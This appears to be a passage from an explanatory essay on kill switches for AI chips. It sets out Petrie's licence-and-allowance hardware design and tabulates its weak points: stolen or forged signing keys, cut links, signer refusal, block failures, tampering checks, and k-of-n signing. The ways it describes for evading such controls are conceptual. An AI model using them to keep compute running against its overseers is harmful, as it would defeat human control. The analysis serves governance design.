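1. When the chip is switched on, each block starts with an allowance of zero and generates a random 128-bit number.
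2. The chip sends these numbers, probably through its owner, to an authoriser. The authoriser signs a licence for each number with a private key.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuits, and checks that the licence matches its number. If both checks succeed, it adds to the allowance. An old licence fails because it carries a different number.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work, such as directing data to the right place, and the chip's results become useless.

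The design relies on withdrawal because a stop command might never reach a smuggled chip in a shielded room without an internet connection. Tampering is difficult because an attacker would have to bypass most of the many blocks without damaging the circuits they control. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the transistors in an Nvidia H100.

Petrie doesn't settle who should sign the licences, but suggests national regulators or countries that have joined an international agreement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a central authority that would use licence renewals as a "pause button" for AI development. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that an unlicensed chip could slow down instead of stopping, which would do less harm to an honest owner whose renewal was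 late.

The signer is again a concentrated target. Unlike the key to an ordinary stop command, though, its key would let a thief keep chips running but not halt them. To halt them, an attacker has to prevent the signer from signing.

| Event | Effect on the chips | Petrie's safeguard | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the key | They run without permission | Several parties must sign, with separate keys for different batches | More parties can hold up a renewal |
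| An attacker destroys every copy of the key | They stop permanently | Encrypted backups in different places | More places to steal a copy from |
| Someone cuts the link to the signer | They stop when their allowance runs out | Licences that last for days, and emergency delivery by satellite or by hand | A genuine stop also takes days |
| The signer refuses to renew | They stop when their allowance runs out | None; the paper leaves authorisation decisions aside | The owner has no technical remedy |

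Even when long licences have days left, an attacker could stop a data centre at once by cutting both its electricity and its link to the signer, because a chip's allowance returns to zero whenever it loses power. At Petrie's estimate of about 10 kilobytes of random numbers per chip, 100,000 chips would produce about a gigabyte, which fits on a memory stick. But somebody would have to carry the numbers out and the licences back by hand before any work could resume.

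The public key is wired into the chip, so it is hard to tamper with but can't be replaced. If the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 turn out to affect it, an attacker might be able to forge licences for the rest of the chip's life. Petrie mixes several kinds of block to guard against such failures, including some that resist quantum computers and some that use no cryptography. This makes the chip less likely to keep running when it should stop, but the chip then depends on every kind working. Even with one kind, if each of 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given year, about 1% of chips would have a block fail that year.

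Petrie's earlier *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes putting the licence check in the chip's built-in software, ideally through an update to chips already sold. This would be quicker to introduce and easier to repair, but he later warned that a sophisticated physical attack might succeed by defeating only one part of the design.

### How well the usual replies work

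Defenders of a kill switch can reply that it avoids the worst consequence of exceptional access if it can only pause a system, and cannot read its data, erase anything or install software. This is a strong reply for hosted models and customer-run copies. It is weaker for chips, because pausing every AI chip of one generation would be a disaster by itself. The switch's function may also expand. Petrie suggests that later licences could permit only particular models or approved work, and that the blocks could record what the chip computes. Such a system might reveal a customer's secrets.

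Publishing the design would let outsiders look for hidden flaws. Clipper's encryption method was classified, but Petrie's main design keeps no secrets on the chip, so its makers could publish everything except the signer's private key. If outsiders found flaws in the design for a hosted or customer-run model, the supplier could fix them in an update. For chips, they would have to find the flaws before manufacture and also check that the factory had built the published design. Petrie proposes taking apart a sample of finished chips and photographing the circuits. If 1% of the chips had a detectable alteration, examining 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Publishing the design wouldn't make the signer's key less valuable or deter governments that want to control it.

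A k-of-n rule, which requires at least k of n signers to approve an action, makes it harder for one thief or one government to act alone. For a hosted model, though, a government can bypass the signers by ordering the company to end access another way. The rule works for a customer-run copy if the customer controls the machines that enforce it. Licensed chips need signatures to keep running, so if all five of five countries had to sign, any one of them could stop the chips by refusing. If only three had to sign, it would take three refusals to stop them.

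People could not approve each licence individually. In Petrie's example, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day, would need about 23,000 licences a second. The signers would have to approve a general policy and let servers sign the licences. An intruder who disabled enough of those servers could stop the chips without persuading anyone.

Leaving control with the owner is the best answer to the backdoor objection for models that customers run themselves. A hospital could hold the only stop key for its own copy and use it if the model misbehaved, without giving the supplier or a foreign government a way in. The provider of a hosted model can already stop it. An owner could also lock stolen chips. But owner control is useless against a smuggler who bought the chips or a developer who wants to keep a dangerous model running, because the owner is then the person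 the switch is meant to stop. To stop that owner, a government needs someone else to have control, and every foreign buyer then has to trust that party.
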